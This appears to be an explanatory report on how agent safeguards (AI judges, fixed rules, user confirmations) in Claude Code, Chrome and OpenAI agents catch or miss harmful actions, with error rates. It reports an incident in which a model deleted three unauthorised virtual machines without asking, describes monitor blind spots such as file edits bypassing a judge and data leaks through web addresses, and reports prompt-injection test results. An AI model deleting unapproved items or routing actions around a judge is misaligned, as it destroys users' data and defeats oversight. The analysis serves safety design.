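L, the loss from a wrong action, depends on whether the action can be undone. If an agent deletes a recording by mistake, L is the minute it takes to restore it from the trash, or the value of the recording if the app has erased it.

Users don't always recognise a harmful action, though. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers of Claude Code, an agent that writes software and runs commands. Partway through each session, one ordinary request for permission was replaced by a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. If d is the chance that the user rejects a harmful action, interrupting prevents an expected loss of d × p × L, so the rule becomes

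d × p × L > C

The next table applies both rules to the example above and measures the loss in the user's working time, assuming an interruption takes 10 seconds.

| Action | Probability of harm | Smallest loss worth an interruption if the user is always right | If the user rejects 13.6% of harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge rejects it | 2.2% | 8 minutes | 56 minutes |
| There is no judge | 0.2% | 1.4 hours | 10 hours |
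| The judge approves it | 0.05% | 5.6 hours | 41 hours |

A large payment or the deletion of an irreplaceable recording may justify interrupting the user even if the judge approves, which is a good reason to ask before every important purchase or permanent deletion. Moving a file to the trash isn't worth an interruption, even if the judge objects, because the user can restore it in a minute. This leaves the judge's verdict to be used mainly for actions with moderate consequences.

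False alarms also make real warnings less effective. The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after answering 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue".

### What the judges miss

Judges can miss effects that the screen doesn't show. In one of DeAction's errors, the user wanted help with text alignment and the agent clicked a toolbar button. DeAction predicted that the click would change the formatting and approved it, but the button opened the print dialog. That mistake was harmless, but misjudging a Delete button in the same way might not be.

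A judge can do better if it receives the missing information. Anthropic's system now gives its judge the current state of the code project, including which changes are unsaved, before a command that could discard them. VeriSafe Agent's triggers do a similar job for apps, but only where developers have added them.

An agent can take the right kind of action on the wrong item. NeuralTrust, a security company, recounts an incident from OpenAI's report on its GPT-5.6 model. The model had permission to delete three named virtual machines (simulated computers that run on a server). It couldn't find them, so it deleted three others without asking. A judge could approve this if it checks only whether deleting virtual machines fits the request and doesn't compare the names.

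The judge also has to determine which item the agent's click will hit. DeAction rejected a correct click on a presentation program's Slide menu because it matched the coordinates to the Window menu. A similar error in a list of recordings could lead it to approve deleting the wrong recording.

**Harm can build up from harmless steps.** Reading a private file and opening a web page are each harmless alone, but together they can leak the file, because a web address can carry data to whoever runs the site. DeAction judges one action at a time. Its summaries may reveal a pattern, but Ning and colleagues list this kind of gradual harm as an unsolved problem.

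Waghmare and Sufi's guard has a fixed rule that once an agent has read any data, every action that could send data out counts as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. They tested the rule on recordings of earlier agent runs. They could identify the harmful action in 29 successful attacks, and the guard would have asked for approval before that action in all 29. A simpler rule that asked before actions that change something would have done so in 18. All 11 extra catches depended on treating web pages as a possible route for leaks.

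Both rules would interrupt people often. Over 1,209 runs without an attack, the guard would have triggered 1,904 approval requests and the simpler rule 1,895. The agent completed its task in 770 of these runs, but only 119 of those would have finished without a request from the guard.

### Checks in released agents

Google uses both a judge and fixed rules in Chrome, where a Gemini model can operate web pages for the user. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a second Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, that approves or vetoes each proposed action. After a veto, the agent receives feedback and plans again. If it fails repeatedly, the agent can return control to the user.

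The critic receives only a description of the proposed action, not the web page, so malicious text on the page can't reach it directly. But the critic also can't tell whether the agent is about to delete the right item unless the description includes the item's name.

Chrome also asks the user for confirmation before the agent opens a banking or medical site or signs in with a saved password. It identifies the sites by comparing their addresses with a fixed list. For purchases, payments, messages and other consequential actions, Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause", so this protection depends on a model recognising that an action is consequential. Parker doesn't name deletions and gives no error rates.

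OpenAI has relied partly on the agent's own judgement. The *Operator System Card* describes safeguards for Operator, a browser agent from January 2025, including refusing high-risk tasks, asking for confirmation before critical actions, and monitoring. For the May 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) trained the model on examples of when to ask and when to refuse. Training the agent to decide for itself avoids the delay of a separate judge, but it has the same weakness as a policy that scores its own proposals.

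OpenAI's July 2026 report on GPT-5.6 includes one test for accidental data destruction and another for confirmations during computer use, so OpenAI now measures these failures separately from task success. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that can operate computers, followed in September (Fortune, 2026).

Anthropic has published the most detailed error rates, although they come from Claude Code and mostly concern typed commands rather than clicks. Claude Code used to ask the user before running commands or changing files, and users approved 97% of these requests. Since August 2026, auto mode has been the default for most individual and team subscribers. In this mode, a judge blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed at systems that aren't the user's. Claude then looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to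 asking for approval.

The blog gu-log (2026) summarises the error rates that Anthropic published in March for the judge's two stages. A strict first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real actions, and the second stage reduced this to 0.4%. But the second stage also increased the share of misses among 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, from 6.6% after the first stage to 17% after both.

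In the earlier example of 10,000 steps, the rates for both stages would give about 17 catches, 3 misses and 40 false alarms, compared with DeAction's 680 false alarms. The comparison favours Anthropic's judge, because the text of a typed command specifies exactly what it will do, whereas a click has to be matched to a button. The miss rate is also uncertain because it is based on only 52 cases.

In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so some of that difference may come from the kinds of work they were doing.

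Anthropic also commissioned a test of planted instructions, which included tasks in a browser. None of 720 attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded without auto mode, so the test provides little evidence of what the judge adds. 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with the automatic review in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a separate stress test of auto mode with a less favourable result. In 128 scenarios where the limits of the agent's permission were unclear, auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. Many got through because the agent made the change by editing a file, which bypassed the judge. The miss rate should be lower in everyday use because the scenarios were deliberately ambiguous, but even a more accurate judge would not have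 caught the file edits.

In late October 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default in most Claude apps, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.
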